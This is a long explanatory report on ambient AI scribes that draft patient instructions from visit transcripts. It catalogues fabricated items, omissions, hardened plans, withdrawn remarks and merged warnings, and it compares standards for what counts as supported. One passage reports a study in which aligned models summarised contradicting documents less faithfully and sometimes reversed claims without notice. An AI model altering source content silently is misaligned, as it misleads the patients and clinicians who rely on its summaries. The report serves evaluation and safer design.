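# Patient instructions drafted by AI from visit transcripts: fabricated items and verbatim-only rules

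## How a recorded visit becomes instructions for the patient

An ambient AI scribe is software that records a medical visit, transcribes it and drafts documents from the transcript. The main document is the clinician's note for the medical record. Many products now also draft patient instructions, a plain-language document the patient receives after the visit. American clinics often call this an after-visit summary. The drafts read well and save typing, but they sometimes contain advice, follow-up or warnings that nobody gave during the visit.

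### One visit, step by step

In an invented example, a 58-year-old woman sees her family doctor about a knee that has hurt since a weekend of gardening. The doctor examines it, suspects a strain, and tells her to take ibuprofen with food for a week and to rest the knee. The doctor adds, "If it hasn't settled in two weeks, we might think about an X-ray," and tells her to call the same day if the knee turns hot and swollen or she runs a fever.

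With the patient's consent, a phone on the desk records all this. Speech recognition software then turns the sound into text and can introduce the first errors. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 studies of AI-assisted clinical documentation, describes a test of ten speech recognition systems on narrated orthodontic records. One system turned an instruction to wear a facemask for at least 16 hours a day into at least ten minutes. Short sounds such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", which often stand for yes and no, were frequently transcribed wrongly or left out. If the doctor asks about stomach ulcers before suggesting ibuprofen and the patient answers "uh-uh", the transcript may omit the answer.

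The software also labels the speakers, a step called diarisation. If a patient says that her sister swears by copper bracelets and the software labels the speaker as the doctor, the remark becomes the doctor's recommendation, and a draft that follows the transcript faithfully will repeat it. Relatives and interpreters add more voices to label. Ambience Healthcare, a scribe vendor, advertises that its product assigns each comment to the right person on its page for patients, *Real attention is the start of real care*.

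Next, a large language model (a neural network trained on large quantities of text to predict the next word) receives the transcript and a prompt, which contains written instructions for what to produce. O'Kane and colleagues point out that transcription requires fidelity to what people said, whereas drafting requires judgment about what is relevant and what can safely be omitted. Some systems also give the model material from the patient's existing health record, so a draft can contain a correct fact that nobody mentioned during the visit.

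Products draft the instructions from different source texts. *A Custom-Built Ambient Scribe Reduces Cognitive Load and Documentation Burden* (Morse, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at the telehealth company Included Health that drafts both the note and the instructions from the visit transcript. The sample request in Nabla's developer page *Generate patient instructions* uses the drafted note instead, although the service accepts other inputs. Buyers may want to ask which source a product uses. If the instructions come from the note, mistakes that the clinician corrects in the note do not reach the patient, but mistakes that the clinician misses do. Comparing the two documents will not reveal those mistakes, because they appear in both.

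The clinician then reads, edits and approves the drafts. In one simulation that O'Kane and colleagues cite, editing took an average of 4.5 minutes per note. Missing content is harder to catch at this stage because the clinician has to notice something that is not on the page.

Products differ in how they release the summary to the patient. According to Abridge's *View a Patient Visit Summary*, the patient summary is not sent to the health record with the clinician's note, so the clinician has to copy and paste it. Commure's *After Visit Summaries* describes a setting that automatically generates a summary for every visit and a button that emails it to the patient. Both designs let the clinician edit the summary first, but they differ in how much the clinician must do before an unread draft reaches the patient.

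Retention periods for the recordings also vary. Business Insider's *Cleveland Clinic Doctors Are Embracing Ambient AI Scribes* (2026) reports that Cleveland Clinic keeps its recordings for about 30 days and cannot retrieve them afterwards. A patient who questions a line in the instructions two months after the visit may find that nobody can check it against the recording.

### The note and the instructions

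Clinicians commonly write the note in a four-part format known as SOAP. The subjective part records what the patient reports, such as knee pain since the weekend. The objective part covers examination findings and measurements, such as mild swelling and a full range of movement. The assessment gives the clinician's judgment, in this case a probable strain. The plan lists treatment, tests, referrals and follow-up, and patient instructions resemble this part most.

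Patient instructions resemble the plan in a clinician's note only in content. A plan for a sore knee might read "NSAID with food x 7d, rest, consider XR if no improvement 2 wk". Another clinician would understand "consider XR" to mean that an X-ray is a possibility. The patient needs a full sentence, and the person or AI writing it must decide how to convey "consider" to someone who will act on it. The note also has readers who play no part in the patient's care at home. Ambience Healthcare's *The Only AI Platform Built for the Full Clinical Workflow* promotes its assessment and plan drafts partly as support for the diagnosis codes on the bill. In *How 3 systems use AI notes to help patients*, Jonah Feldman, a physician at NYU Langone Health, told Becker's Hospital Review that notes are "truly a physician-to-physician communication".

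Patient instructions, by contrast, have to guide someone without medical training through the next days or weeks. *Improving Patient Understanding of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Russell, Jacobson and Pavlic, 2024) lists six things they should cover when a patient leaves an emergency department: the diagnosis, new medications, care at home, how long the illness should last, reasons to return, and follow-up. The recommended reading level is American sixth grade, or about age 11 to 12, and earlier studies found emergency instructions written at least four grades above that. Abridge aims for an eighth-grade level in its summaries. Writing at either level means replacing many of the words a doctor uses in the visit.

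The "reasons to return" are part of what clinicians call safety-netting, which means telling patients which signs should make them seek help, and how soon. *The impact of teach-back on patient recall and understanding of discharge information*, a study in an emergency department, concluded that the information patients receive at discharge is often incomplete, "especially concerning return precautions". When a clinician leaves out this advice, even a perfect transcript of the visit will not contain it.

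A clinician reading the note is also better placed to catch a mistake than a patient reading the instructions. The clinician conducted the visit, knows what a normal plan looks like and can correct the note before signing it. The patient was also there, but often in pain or worried, and reads the instructions later to find out what to do.

In *Factors associated with patient recall of key information*, Laws, Lee and colleagues (2018) measured how much patients remembered about a week after a visit. They recorded 189 visits by 101 patients at two cardiology clinics and a kidney clinic, then telephoned the patients. The interviewer first asked what they remembered and then prompted them on anything they had left out. Patients recalled 49% of decisions and recommendations accurately without help and another 36% accurately after a prompt. They recalled the remaining 15% wrongly or not at all.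 Patients who had not finished high school accurately recalled 38% of items without a prompt, compared with 65% for college graduates. Doctors reviewed the key decisions at the end of only 27 visits, and the researchers counted only ten times when anyone asked a patient to repeat information back.

Other studies give different figures, partly because they count different things. *Does information structuring improve recall of discharge information?*, a trial with emergency patients, counted single utterances and found that patients could immediately repeat 27.8% of what the physician had told them. *What factors affect patients' recall of general practitioners' advice?* looked at patients with one health problem each and found that, given four instructions, they would almost certainly fail to recall one or two. That study did not support the often-quoted claim that patients immediately forget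 40% to 80% of medical information, so the highest estimates of forgetting deserve some caution.

The 36% that patients remembered when prompted may matter most here. A written sheet is such a prompt, and a good one could help them recall much of what they have forgotten. But patients who rely on the sheet to remember the conversation will presumably find a false line hard to reject, because they cannot easily tell an item they forgot from one the doctor never mentioned.

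### Who makes these drafts and who uses them

Cleveland Clinic, a large non-profit health system in Ohio, uses Ambience's software to draft both a note and an after-visit summary with instructions. A physician reviews every summary before it goes out. The clinic chose the product after having about 250 physicians try five products in 2024. By its own account in *Less Typing, More Talking*, it began offering the software to its US outpatient clinicians in spring 2025, and more than 4,000 of the 6,000 eligible were using it within 15 weeks. Active users relied on it for 76% of their scheduled office visits. Business Insider later put the number of users at about 5,000. Eric Boose, the physician who led the pilot, told Becker's Hospital Review that patients particularly value having the summary in writing after a visit with difficult news.

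National figures point the same way, though they measure several different things:

- **Hospitals.** *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) found that 62.6% of US hospitals on the health record software of Epic, the country's largest vendor, had adopted an ambient tool by June 2025. The count includes every hospital in an adopting health system, even where the rollout was still under way.
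- **Physicians.** In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 30% of physicians reported using AI to create discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, up from 20% in 2024. The survey treats these as one category, so it gives no separate figure for patient instructions.
- **Visits.** Having a scribe does not mean using it every time. RheumNow's *Modest Benefits with AI Scribes on EHR Documentation* (2026) reports on a study of more than 1,800 scribe users at five US institutions, of whom only 32% used the tool in more than half of their visits.

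Use is still growing. Stanford Health Care had expected 30% adoption at this stage but reached 48%, according to *Ambient AI adoption isn't going as planned* (Bruce, 2026).

AI scribes that clinics buy for writing notes often produce patient instructions too. Ambience sells a "Patient Instructions Generator", and Abridge produces a patient summary alongside the note. Microsoft lists after-visit summaries among the functions of Dragon Copilot, which it offers to physicians in the United States, Canada and eight European countries. Nabla provides a button for instructions once the note is ready, and Heidi, in *Work smart*, promises patient summaries, progress notes and referral letters from a single consultation. Epic's announcement of AI Charting, a built-in scribe released in 2026, covers notes and orders but does not mention patient instructions. A separate Epic feature list (2025) includes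 writing them "based on clinical notes".

### Names for the errors

Whether a line in a draft counts as an error depends on the support standard, the rule for deciding whether the transcript supports an item. A strict standard allows only quotation, while looser ones also allow paraphrase or reasonable inference. The examples below come from the invented knee visit.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
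| Unsupported item | A statement in the draft that the transcript does not back under the stated support standard | "Avoid stairs and kneeling." The doctor said only to rest the knee. |
| Fabrication | An unsupported item with no basis in the visit at all | "Put ice on the knee three times a day." Nobody mentioned ice. |
| Omission | Something said in the visit that matters and is missing from the draft | The draft has no line about calling the same day for a hot, swollen knee or a fever. |
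| Hardening | Turning a possibility, option or condition into a settled fact or order | "You will have an X-ray in two weeks." The doctor said "we might think about" one. |

The standard has to be set before the review because reviewers could otherwise disagree about the line on stairs. A reviewer who accepts reasonable inference might keep it as a fair account of what resting a knee involves, while one who insists on quotation would delete it. Both would delete the line on ice, but a busy clinician can miss it because ice is ordinary advice for a strained knee and looks like something they would have said.

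Much of the research sorts errors into only two groups. O'Kane and colleagues, for instance, describe hallucinations, meaning information that is not in the source, and omissions, which made up most of the errors in the studies they reviewed. Hardening doesn't fit neatly into either group. The X-ray and the two weeks both came up in the visit, but the draft dropped the "if" and the "might". A reviewer who searches the transcript for "X-ray" will find it and may move on, and the patient may then expect a test that the doctor had only raised as a possibility.

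A fluent AI draft can include items that nobody said during the visit, and a patient at home has little to help distinguish them from the doctor's advice. A rule against adding anything can prevent this, but it can also exclude things the patient needs, such as a plain-language explanation or a warning the doctor meant but never said.

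## Why drafts contain things nobody said

A reviewer with the transcript can find items in a draft that nobody said, but explaining how they got there is harder. Commercial scribes are closed products, so outside researchers usually see the finished note but not the prompt or model that produced it. Most explanations of a particular error are therefore inferred from experiments on other systems, in which researchers changed one thing, such as the output format, and compared the results.

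Most of the documented cases also come from clinicians' notes. They are still relevant to patient instructions because products draft those instructions from either the note or the same transcript.

### Speech recognition errors

Some additions are already in the transcript before drafting begins. Morse and colleagues report that Included Health's scribe, for instance, works from transcripts made by Whisper, an open speech recognition model from OpenAI. Whisper encodes the sound, and then its decoder, which is itself a language model, writes the text. When the sound is weak or absent, the decoder relies on what text is likely in general and can produce a fluent sentence that nobody spoke.

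Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, gave one version of Whisper 42 clips of room noise without speech. The model wrote words for 61.9% of the clips and at least a punctuation mark for every one. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a study in which the same version produced text for 40.3% of recordings without speech. Invented text is much rarer when people are talking. Both papers cite a 2024 study of recordings from research on aphasia, a language disorder, in which about 1% of transcriptions contained invented phrases or sentences. The rate was higher for speakers who paused longer. Medical visits also have long pauses, such as when the doctor examines a knee or types, but neither paper measured them.

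Recording conditions also matter. Zolkepli searched several speech collections for clips that made Whisper repeat itself or write words where nobody was speaking. Such clips made up 2.94% of meeting recordings made with a distant microphone and 0.01% of carefully prepared readings. A phone on a doctor's desk records in conditions more like those of the meetings, so a vendor's test on clean audio may understate the problem.

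Training a model to write nothing during silence can also make it miss real speech. One modified version of Whisper wrote words for only 16.7% of the silent clips, but it recovered only 41.1% of spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for an unmodified version. In a clinic, that would mean fewer fabrications but more omissions.

Mishearing is the more familiar problem. Meijer and de Jong (2026) report in *Transforming Cardiology with AI* that Epic's scribe, which they used at a hospital in Amsterdam, turned pantoprazole, a stomach medicine, into "plantenzorg", Dutch for plant care. It turned nebivolol, a heart medicine, into a note that the patient was having no fun. The second error reads like an ordinary symptom report. A drafting model receives only text, so it can turn a garbled word into a proper sentence and remove the clumsy wording that might have warned a reader.

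A clinician will probably notice plant care in a medication list, but a substitution that makes medical sense is harder to spot. *One note in three*, an August 2026 audit of three commercial scribes by Fox, Markham and colleagues, found a note in which Cetraben, a skin moisturiser, had become cetirizine, an allergy tablet. The names sound alike, which suggests mishearing, but the drafting model could also have made the swap.

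### What such documents usually contain

A language model learns from its training text which statements tend to appear together. Discharge papers usually end with follow-up appointments and warning signs, so a model writing one is likely to include them whether or not the source mentions any. Researchers noticed this before today's large models existed. In *Learning to Write Notes in Electronic Health Records* (2018), a model given little more than the note type and a short hint produced a radiology report with the right headings and plausible findings, but the wrong age for the patient.

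In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to summarise 100 emergency visits and told it not to include anything absent from the source. Emergency physicians in training checked each summary and found 11 cases of outpatient specialist follow-up that nobody had arranged and seven of invented return precautions (warnings about when to come back). One summary included follow-up with both rheumatology and neurology, although the source mentioned neither. In three other cases, GPT-4 added a plan to continue current medication.

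The study used a 2023 version of GPT-4, now several generations old, and it worked from doctors' written notes instead of transcripts. The hospital had also removed identifying details from the notes, so a few of the "invented" warnings may have been in the missing parts. The counts are therefore weak evidence of how often a current scribe invents items. They are more useful for showing what a model adds, which here was largely the standard content of a discharge sheet. The physician who graded the errors gave hallucinations an average potential harm of 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 7.

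In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, an outpatient trial, 47% of staff who answered a survey reported hallucinations, including medications and investigations that nobody had discussed. One doctor wrote that the software "jumped to conclusions that were not my own". Staff also noticed that it tended to favour particular diagnoses and their typical features.

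Why would a learned habit win when the correct information is in front of the model? Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer a mathematical account. They treat an answer as the product of competing associations, one that fits the prompt and one that was simply more common in the training text. In simplified form:

odds of the habitual answer ≈ (how much more common the habitual association was in training) × (how much more strongly it points to its answer)

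When the result is above 1, the habitual answer is more likely. In one example, someone wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, because short distances usually go with walking, even though the car has to be there. On 500 everyday questions of this kind, error rates ranged from 3.6% for a Gemini model to 36.4% for a DeepSeek model. In a separate test about scientists, models often chose the wrong person even though they answered correctly when asked about the deciding fact on its own.

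The derivation assumes that the rest of the prompt does not shift the balance between the two associations. A clear transcript will often shift it, so the formula describes how habit can override the transcript but doesn't predict how often this happens. The questions also forced a choice between two answers, which drafting a document does not. Still, the account would explain why a model can add a routine follow-up appointment that the transcript doesn't mention.

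Another kind of addition fills in what people leave unsaid because they both already know it. *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (2024) uses the term "circumstantial inference" for details that a summary supplies from the situation although nobody stated them. Suppose the doctor tells the woman with the sore knee to take ibuprofen with food, and the draft adds "to protect your stomach". The doctor very likely meant that, but it is not in the transcript.

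Writing for patients may make such additions more common. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* compared summaries of cancer research and found a hallucination rate of 40.6% in plain-language summaries written by human experts, against 9.6% in scientific summaries written by AI. The two sets came from different collections, so the comparison is rough. The paper attributes the higher rate to context that the human writers added to help lay readers. A model trained on good patient writing has presumably learned to add such context too.

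Training can also lead a model to change what the source contains. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of documents that were identical except for the central claim. One version agreed with what the model had learned and the other contradicted it. Every model trained to be helpful and harmless summarised the contradicting version less faithfully, with gaps of 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. On safety topics such as health misinformation, one model reversed the claim without notice in 46.9% of its summaries. The contradicting claims were mostly false or offensive, so a doctor's sound but unusual advice is a different case. Still, the findings are a reason to check closely any line where the doctor departed from standard practice.

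### Headings, minimum counts and examples

The format of a draft can itself cause a model to add things nobody said. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) provides unusually direct evidence of this because it changed only the answer format and kept the input and the question the same. One test used customer support tickets for calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 never made anything up about the customer when it could answer in prose, but when it had to fill in a form with a required field for the customer's mood, it chose a mood in all 20 trials, typically "frustrated". In the form's free-text field for a customer quotation, it wrote that no quotation was available.

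The difference probably arose because a free-text field has room for "not discussed" and a fixed list of moods does not. In a second test, about public reaction to social media posts with no visible replies, ten of the thirteen models invented an answer every time a field was required. GPT-5.5 stopped inventing answers when given an "insufficient evidence" option, but the nine smaller open models still did so in 60% to 100% of trials. Telling models not to guess made no difference for four of the six that Usman tested this way.

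Three Claude models refused to invent anything about the customer, and all four models in that test filled in the form correctly once they had the transcript. But on another form, one of those Claude models invented public reactions in 90% of trials. A buyer can't assume that a model that invents nothing on one form will do the same on another.

Templates for patient instructions can also have required fields, such as a "Follow-up" section that can't be left empty or a list of at least five warning signs. The doctor in the knee visit mentioned only heat, swelling and fever, so the model would have to add two signs the doctor didn't mention. Usman's forms required a minimum number of list items. A minimum word count would plausibly have a similar effect, but the study did not test one.

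Splitting a note into sections can create the same pressure. *Improving Clinical Note Generation from Complex Doctor-Patient Conversation* (2024) describes a system with a separately trained component for each of 15 sections. Before the researchers varied its training data, the allergy component listed penicillin 31.5% of the time, and tended to do so when the conversation mentioned no allergy. It seems to have filled the empty section with penicillin because that is a common entry there.

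A template can also leave things out. Fox and colleagues found that one of the three scribes repeatedly omitted a diagnosis the doctor had told the patient. In one case, the note kept the advice for gastroenteritis without naming the condition. All 53 such findings, from 22 consultations, came from this product and were spread across both of its note formats, so the auditors suspected the format itself.

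Few-shot examples, the sample outputs that developers place in a prompt for the model to imitate, are another source of fabricated items. Included Health uses several when it drafts patient instructions. *WangLab at MEDIQA-Chat 2023* (2023) concluded that example notes mainly guide the structure, style and length of the output. If every example ends with "See your doctor in two weeks", the model may treat that sentence as part of the structure and include it even when nobody said it during the visit.

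Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, tested what happens when training examples contain unsupported items. Two medical annotators compared 100 discharge instructions written by doctors at a Boston hospital with the summaries of the patients' hospital stays, and found 286 unsupported items. Many were probably true, since doctors know things that aren't in a given section of the record. But a model trained on these texts is given only the source and instructions that include more than the source.

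The team then removed the unsupported items and compared the effect on two models from that period:

| Model and examples | Unsupported items per summary |
|---|---|
| Llama 2, trained on 100 original examples | 2.60 |
| Llama 2, trained on 100 cleaned examples | 1.55 |
| GPT-4, prompted with 5 original examples | 0.70 |
| GPT-4, prompted with 5 cleaned examples | 0.40 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 0.45 |

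Cleaning the examples helped Llama 2 considerably, and its summaries missed no more key facts than before. It had little effect on GPT-4, which did about as well with no examples as with clean ones. Each figure is based on only 20 summaries. Real discharge sheets are therefore a risky source of examples for an AI scribe unless someone has checked each line against what the model would have seen.

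### Missing facts replaced with specific ones

Fox and colleagues grouped the errors they verified into clusters of similar mistakes. Those that involve adding or changing content include the following.

| Type of error | Findings | Consultations | Products affected, out of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing allergies and medications | 111 | 33 | 3 |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 34 | 3 |
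| Vague timing turned into a calendar date | 44 | 17 | 2 |
| Planned tests recorded as done | 32 | 11 | 3 |
| Advice or answers from the patient that did not occur in the visit | 20 | 8 | 2 |
| Alternatives recorded as prescriptions or orders | 14 | 4 | 2 |
| Withdrawn treatment recorded as given | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| Urgent warnings reduced to routine follow-up | 10 | 4 | 3 |

Several findings can describe the same mistake, so the number of consultations is a better guide to how widely a problem occurred.

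The most serious invented detail in the allergy cluster was an aspirin allergy in the note from a chest pain consultation. The note listed the allergy as definite, though the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible. Aspirin is an early treatment for a suspected heart attack, so a later doctor who trusted the note might withhold it. Only 20 of the cluster's 111 findings came from the search for fabricated content, and much of the cluster concerns allergies and medications that the notes left out.

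Names and dates show the same pattern. When one patient's name was inaudible, the scribe recorded it as "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. In another consultation the pain had "started yesterday", and the note dated it to mid-morning on August 9, 2026. These scribes had no patient records. A product connected to the health record would normally have the right name and visit date, but the record would not contain new information from the patient that the microphone missed.

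Williams and colleagues saw something similar in text with identifying details removed. GPT-4 filled in the resulting blanks 15 times. In the worst case, it wrote that the patient had vertigo, probably from a stroke, when the actual diagnosis was migraine.

Models probably fill gaps because complete records are far more common in training text than records with marked gaps, which makes a specific value the more likely next word. Stricter prompts do not necessarily prevent this. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a system in Taiwan that sometimes gave an average body temperature that was not in the record. The developers told the model to use only the information provided and had nurses confirm every note, but still considered the remaining risk unacceptable. They now display vital signs directly from the record.

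Models can mark information as missing when their design allows it. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (Menz, Scarfo and colleagues, 2026) tested a scribe on 100 simulated interviews about patients' medications. Some details were visible on the packaging, but nobody read them aloud. With only the audio, the scribe marked 358 items as missing and entered wrong information for 52. A reader can follow up on an item marked missing but can't tell an invented value from a correct one just by looking at it.

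### Plans and choices recorded as done

The audit includes two clear cases of hardening. In one consultation, the patient still had to arrange an ECG (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) with reception, but the note listed it as performed in the clinic that day. In another, the doctor offered a choice between two antibiotics, but the note listed both as prescribed.

Either error could easily carry over into patient instructions. A patient who reads that the ECG is finished has no reason to book it, and one who sees two antibiotics may take both. Changing a few words can also change an instruction. Menz and colleagues found an entry in which a medicine to take "when required" became "one or two tablets at night". It was one of three wrong dosing entries out of 372, so such errors were rare, at least in that system.

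No study has established why the audited scribes made these changes. One plausible reason is that clinical notes mostly list completed actions in short phrases, which makes "ECG performed" a more familiar line than "patient to ask reception about an ECG". Condensing a long exchange into a single line may also contribute, because words like "or", "if" and "might" are easily lost. A reviewer can check the verbs and connecting words for these errors.

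### Withdrawn remarks

People correct themselves while they talk. In one consultation the doctor proposed a thumb spica, a splint that holds the thumb still, and then said, "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". Two of the three scribes recorded that the spica had been applied. Some of the notes also contradicted their own plan.

All 11 findings in this cluster come from that one consultation, and Fox and colleagues estimate that they represent about two separate errors. The findings show that the failure happened in two products, but not how common it is.

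AI scribes may be making the same kind of error as in an example from Hu and colleagues. Their prompt described a physicist who did not formulate special relativity and asked the model to choose between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein. A model may still answer Einstein, because the link between Einstein and relativity outweighs the word "not". Similarly, a scribe may include a splint for an injured hand after someone has ruled it out, because a splint is an ordinary treatment and the words that cancel it are brief and informal. This explanation is a guess, because the auditors could only observe the scribes from outside.

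A withdrawn remark looks like a normal instruction in the draft, and a quotation from the transcript appears to support it. A reviewer has to read past the first mention in the transcript to find the correction.

### Advice from another time or another clinic

Patients often tell one doctor what another has said. Meijer and de Jong once found the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a draft from their cardiology clinic. The patient had been describing their cancer treatment, which the cardiologist did not direct. The model had apparently put part of the patient's history in the plan.

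In a similar case from the audit, a clinician asked whether a previous doctor had discussed the risks of aspirin, and the note recorded that the patient had received this advice in the current consultation. A later reader would believe that the clinician had discussed bleeding risk that day. If the same error reached the instructions, the patient might read about advice they had never heard.

Access to the health record may reduce some errors but also lead drafts to include more things nobody said. Meijer and de Jong value Epic's use of the chart because it can match a spoken "diuretic" to the exact drug and dose. But records contain a lot of old information. In *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, a study at a Japanese hospital, 12 of the 19 hallucinations involved outdated information presented as current, such as earlier measurements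 of what a patient could do.

In each of these cases, the model kept the content but lost who said it or what time it referred to. A transcript gives few reliable signals of either, since a patient may move from last year's treatment to today's pain within one sentence. Speaker labels can help if they are correct, but they do not mark time. One clue to such an error is an instruction outside the clinic's specialty. An instruction to continue chemotherapy stands out in a cardiology draft but could easily go unnoticed in one from a family doctor.

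### Urgent warnings reduced to routine follow-up

The smallest cluster in the table may matter most for patients at home. In one consultation, the clinician named sudden weight gain as a reason to make contact urgently, but the note attached it to the instruction about booking a routine appointment. Although the sign and the appointment were both correct, the patient would have learned to respond to sudden weight gain by booking a routine appointment.

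Clinicians often give two sets of instructions close together, one for a problem that doesn't improve and another for an emergency. A model that condenses them may pair the sign from one with the action from the other. This is also an inference, but it fits the error well. In the knee visit, a draft might merge the same-day warning about a hot, swollen knee with the two-week wait before a possible X-ray and say, "Contact us if the knee is still painful or swollen after two weeks."

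Every part of that sentence has some basis in the transcript, so a checker looking for invented content could pass it. But the patient might wait two weeks with an infected joint. To catch the error, a reviewer has to check that the draft pairs each warning sign with the action and deadline the doctor gave for it.

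## Deciding what counts as said in the visit

A rule against adding anything that wasn't said in the visit needs a standard for what counts as said. The model that drafts the instructions, any software that checks them and the clinician who approves them all have to apply the same standard.

Many tests only sort statements into supported and unsupported. Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026), in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, argue that this hides differences a reader needs to know about. They asked four commercial AI systems about the revenue of a fictional company described in a short report. All the answers were plausibly supported, but they need different amounts of checking, because one repeated the report's figure exactly, another rounded it, and another assumed, without saying so, that "revenue" in the question meant "total revenue" in the report.

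Sarkar and colleagues propose a detailed set of categories, which they have not yet tested. For patient instructions, three standards cover most of the disagreement:

- **Quotation only.** A line must repeat words from the transcript.
- **Paraphrase.** A line may use other words, provided it means the same as something said in the visit.
- **Reasonable clinical inference.** A line may also state what a trained clinician would conclude from the conversation.

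### One sentence under three standards

*Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample consultation with a man whose upper stomach burns after meals. He has taken ibuprofen almost every day for six months for a sore knee. The doctor orders tests, then tells him in one sentence "I'm going to stop the ibuprofen for now" and that he will start "something to protect your stomach lining", a proton pump inhibitor.

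The lines below are invented, but a model could plausibly write any of them from that sentence and the conversation around it.

| Possible line in the instructions | Quotation only | Paraphrase | Reasonable inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop the ibuprofen for now." | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| "Your new medicine will help protect your stomach." | Not allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| "Avoid similar painkillers, such as naproxen." | Not allowed | Not allowed | Allowed |
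| "Ibuprofen has given you a stomach ulcer." | Not allowed | Not allowed | Allowed, if the reviewer finds the diagnosis reasonable |
| "Take one capsule before breakfast." | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed, because the dose and timing have no source |

The meaning of the ulcer line depends on who reads it. The sample note lists "peptic ulcer disease" as a diagnosis, which Vachhani and colleagues defend as a valid inference. But when the patient asked whether it was serious, the doctor said only that they would need to do some tests. Another clinician would see the pending tests in the note and understand the ulcer as a working diagnosis, while the patient would read that he has an ulcer.

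The borders between the standards are also less clear than they look in the table. The patient said he had smoked for about fifteen years, and the sample note records a "15 pack-year history". A pack-year means a pack a day for a year, and he never said how much he smoked, so the note adds an amount, though it looks like a translation into medical language. Sarkar and colleagues warn that almost any inference can be said to rest on an unstated premise. A written standard therefore needs examples of lines that just pass and just fail.

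### The case for inference

Vachhani and colleagues, who work for the clinical documentation software company Augnito, write about SOAP notes and describe writing one as "an act of interpretation rather than transcription". Doctors turn "after I eat" into "postprandial", sum up a normal examination in a stock phrase and record a diagnosis they never said aloud. A checker that requires an explicit source for every claim will mark all of these as errors. If developers then tune their models to score well on that checker, the notes may match the transcript but lose the reasoning the next doctor needs.

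In their most persuasive example, the man with stomach pain once had a rash from penicillin, and the usual treatment for the bacterium his doctor is testing for includes amoxicillin, which is a penicillin. The doctor did not discuss antibiotics, but the note includes a line advising a penicillin-free regimen if the test is positive. A literal checker flagged that line, although most colleagues would be glad to find it there.

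The paper sorts claims into five tiers:

| Tier | Example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Direct statement | "I have a headache" becomes "headache" | Supported |
| 2. Paraphrase, or a brand name swapped for the generic name | "Pain after every meal" becomes "postprandial pain" | Supported |
| 3. Inference | Burning stomach pain and antacid use become "likely" peptic ulcer disease | Supported |
| 4. Speculated overreach | "No family history" becomes a family history of diabetes | Hallucinated |
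| 5. Contradiction | A patient who denies alcohol gets an alcohol-related entry | Hallucinated |

The authors say the hard decisions fall between tiers 3 and 4. The tier 4 example helps little with these, because it flatly contradicts what the patient said and could just as well belong in tier 5.

To measure the effect of the standard, the team had a language model write notes from 100 anonymised transcripts in a range of specialties. An LLM judge (a language model that reads the transcript and draft and flags errors) then checked the notes under two sets of instructions. Under the literal instructions, the judge flagged every claim that nobody had explicitly stated, and the mean hallucination rate was 35.2%. Under the inference-aware instructions, it accepted paraphrase and reasonable inference, looked terms up in medical databases and called something a hallucination only as a last resort.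 The rate was then 9.1%, close to the 10.4% from human annotators.

The paper attributes most of the literal judge's extra flags to its instructions rather than to real errors. That is a fair reading for notes, but the evidence is weaker than the three figures suggest. Two averages can match even if the judge and the annotators objected to different claims. The second judge also had a new prompt, new reference material and a new procedure, so the comparison can't show which change mattered. Fox and colleagues, whose own error count changed several-fold with the review instruction, hold that neither standard takes priority over the other.

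As a safety floor, even the inference-aware judge must flag any medication, dose, frequency or duration without an equivalent in the conversation, and any test or procedure that nobody mentioned. However, the paper lists an unspoken order for HbA1c, a blood test for diabetes, among the items that the literal judge was wrong to flag. It also accepts "Consider GI referral if symptoms persist", although the doctor never mentioned a specialist. The HbA1c order seems to break the safety floor, so anyone who adopts the standard would have to decide whether the floor or the guideline takes priority.

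Abridge's *The Science of Confabulation Elimination* uses a narrower standard that separates reasonable inferences from questionable ones. An inference is reasonable if other interpretations are highly unlikely and most clinicians would confidently draw the same one from the transcript alone. It is questionable if other interpretations are also plausible. Abridge's example of a reasonable inference is a note that mentions diabetes after a visit in which the doctor continues metformin and monitors HbA1c. But doctors sometimes prescribe metformin for prediabetes too, and a patient would care about the difference. Abridge acknowledges that clinicians may disagree about which inferences are reasonable.

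### Whether that case carries over to patients

Patients are less likely than clinicians to catch a wrong inference, and they will probably act on what they read. For example, the line about avoiding similar painkillers is sensible advice for a man with a suspected ulcer, but a patient who takes low-dose aspirin after a heart attack might decide that aspirin is similar enough and stop taking it. A doctor giving the advice in person would probably have mentioned the exception.

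Some researchers have written strict prompts for patient-facing text. *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives* (2026) includes a prompt for summarizing a person's physiological data in plain language. The summary may include only claims that the record directly supports, with no inferred diagnoses. *DischargeBench* (2026) has a similar prompt for an AI system that explains discharge notes to patients. The system may not offer new diagnoses, change the plan or speculate beyond the note, and it must refer other questions to the doctor. Both prompts work from written records instead of a conversation, and they show only what their designers thought prudent.

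At least one scribe in real use had no rule against inference in its prompt for patient instructions. Morse and colleagues list the prompts behind Included Health's drafts, and every other prompt included a block of requirements that told the model not to make up or infer anything absent from the transcript. The reason for the omission may be mundane, since the same block told the model to write as the clinician and to call the reader "the patient". A buyer who hears that a product has a no-inference rule should ask which documents it covers.

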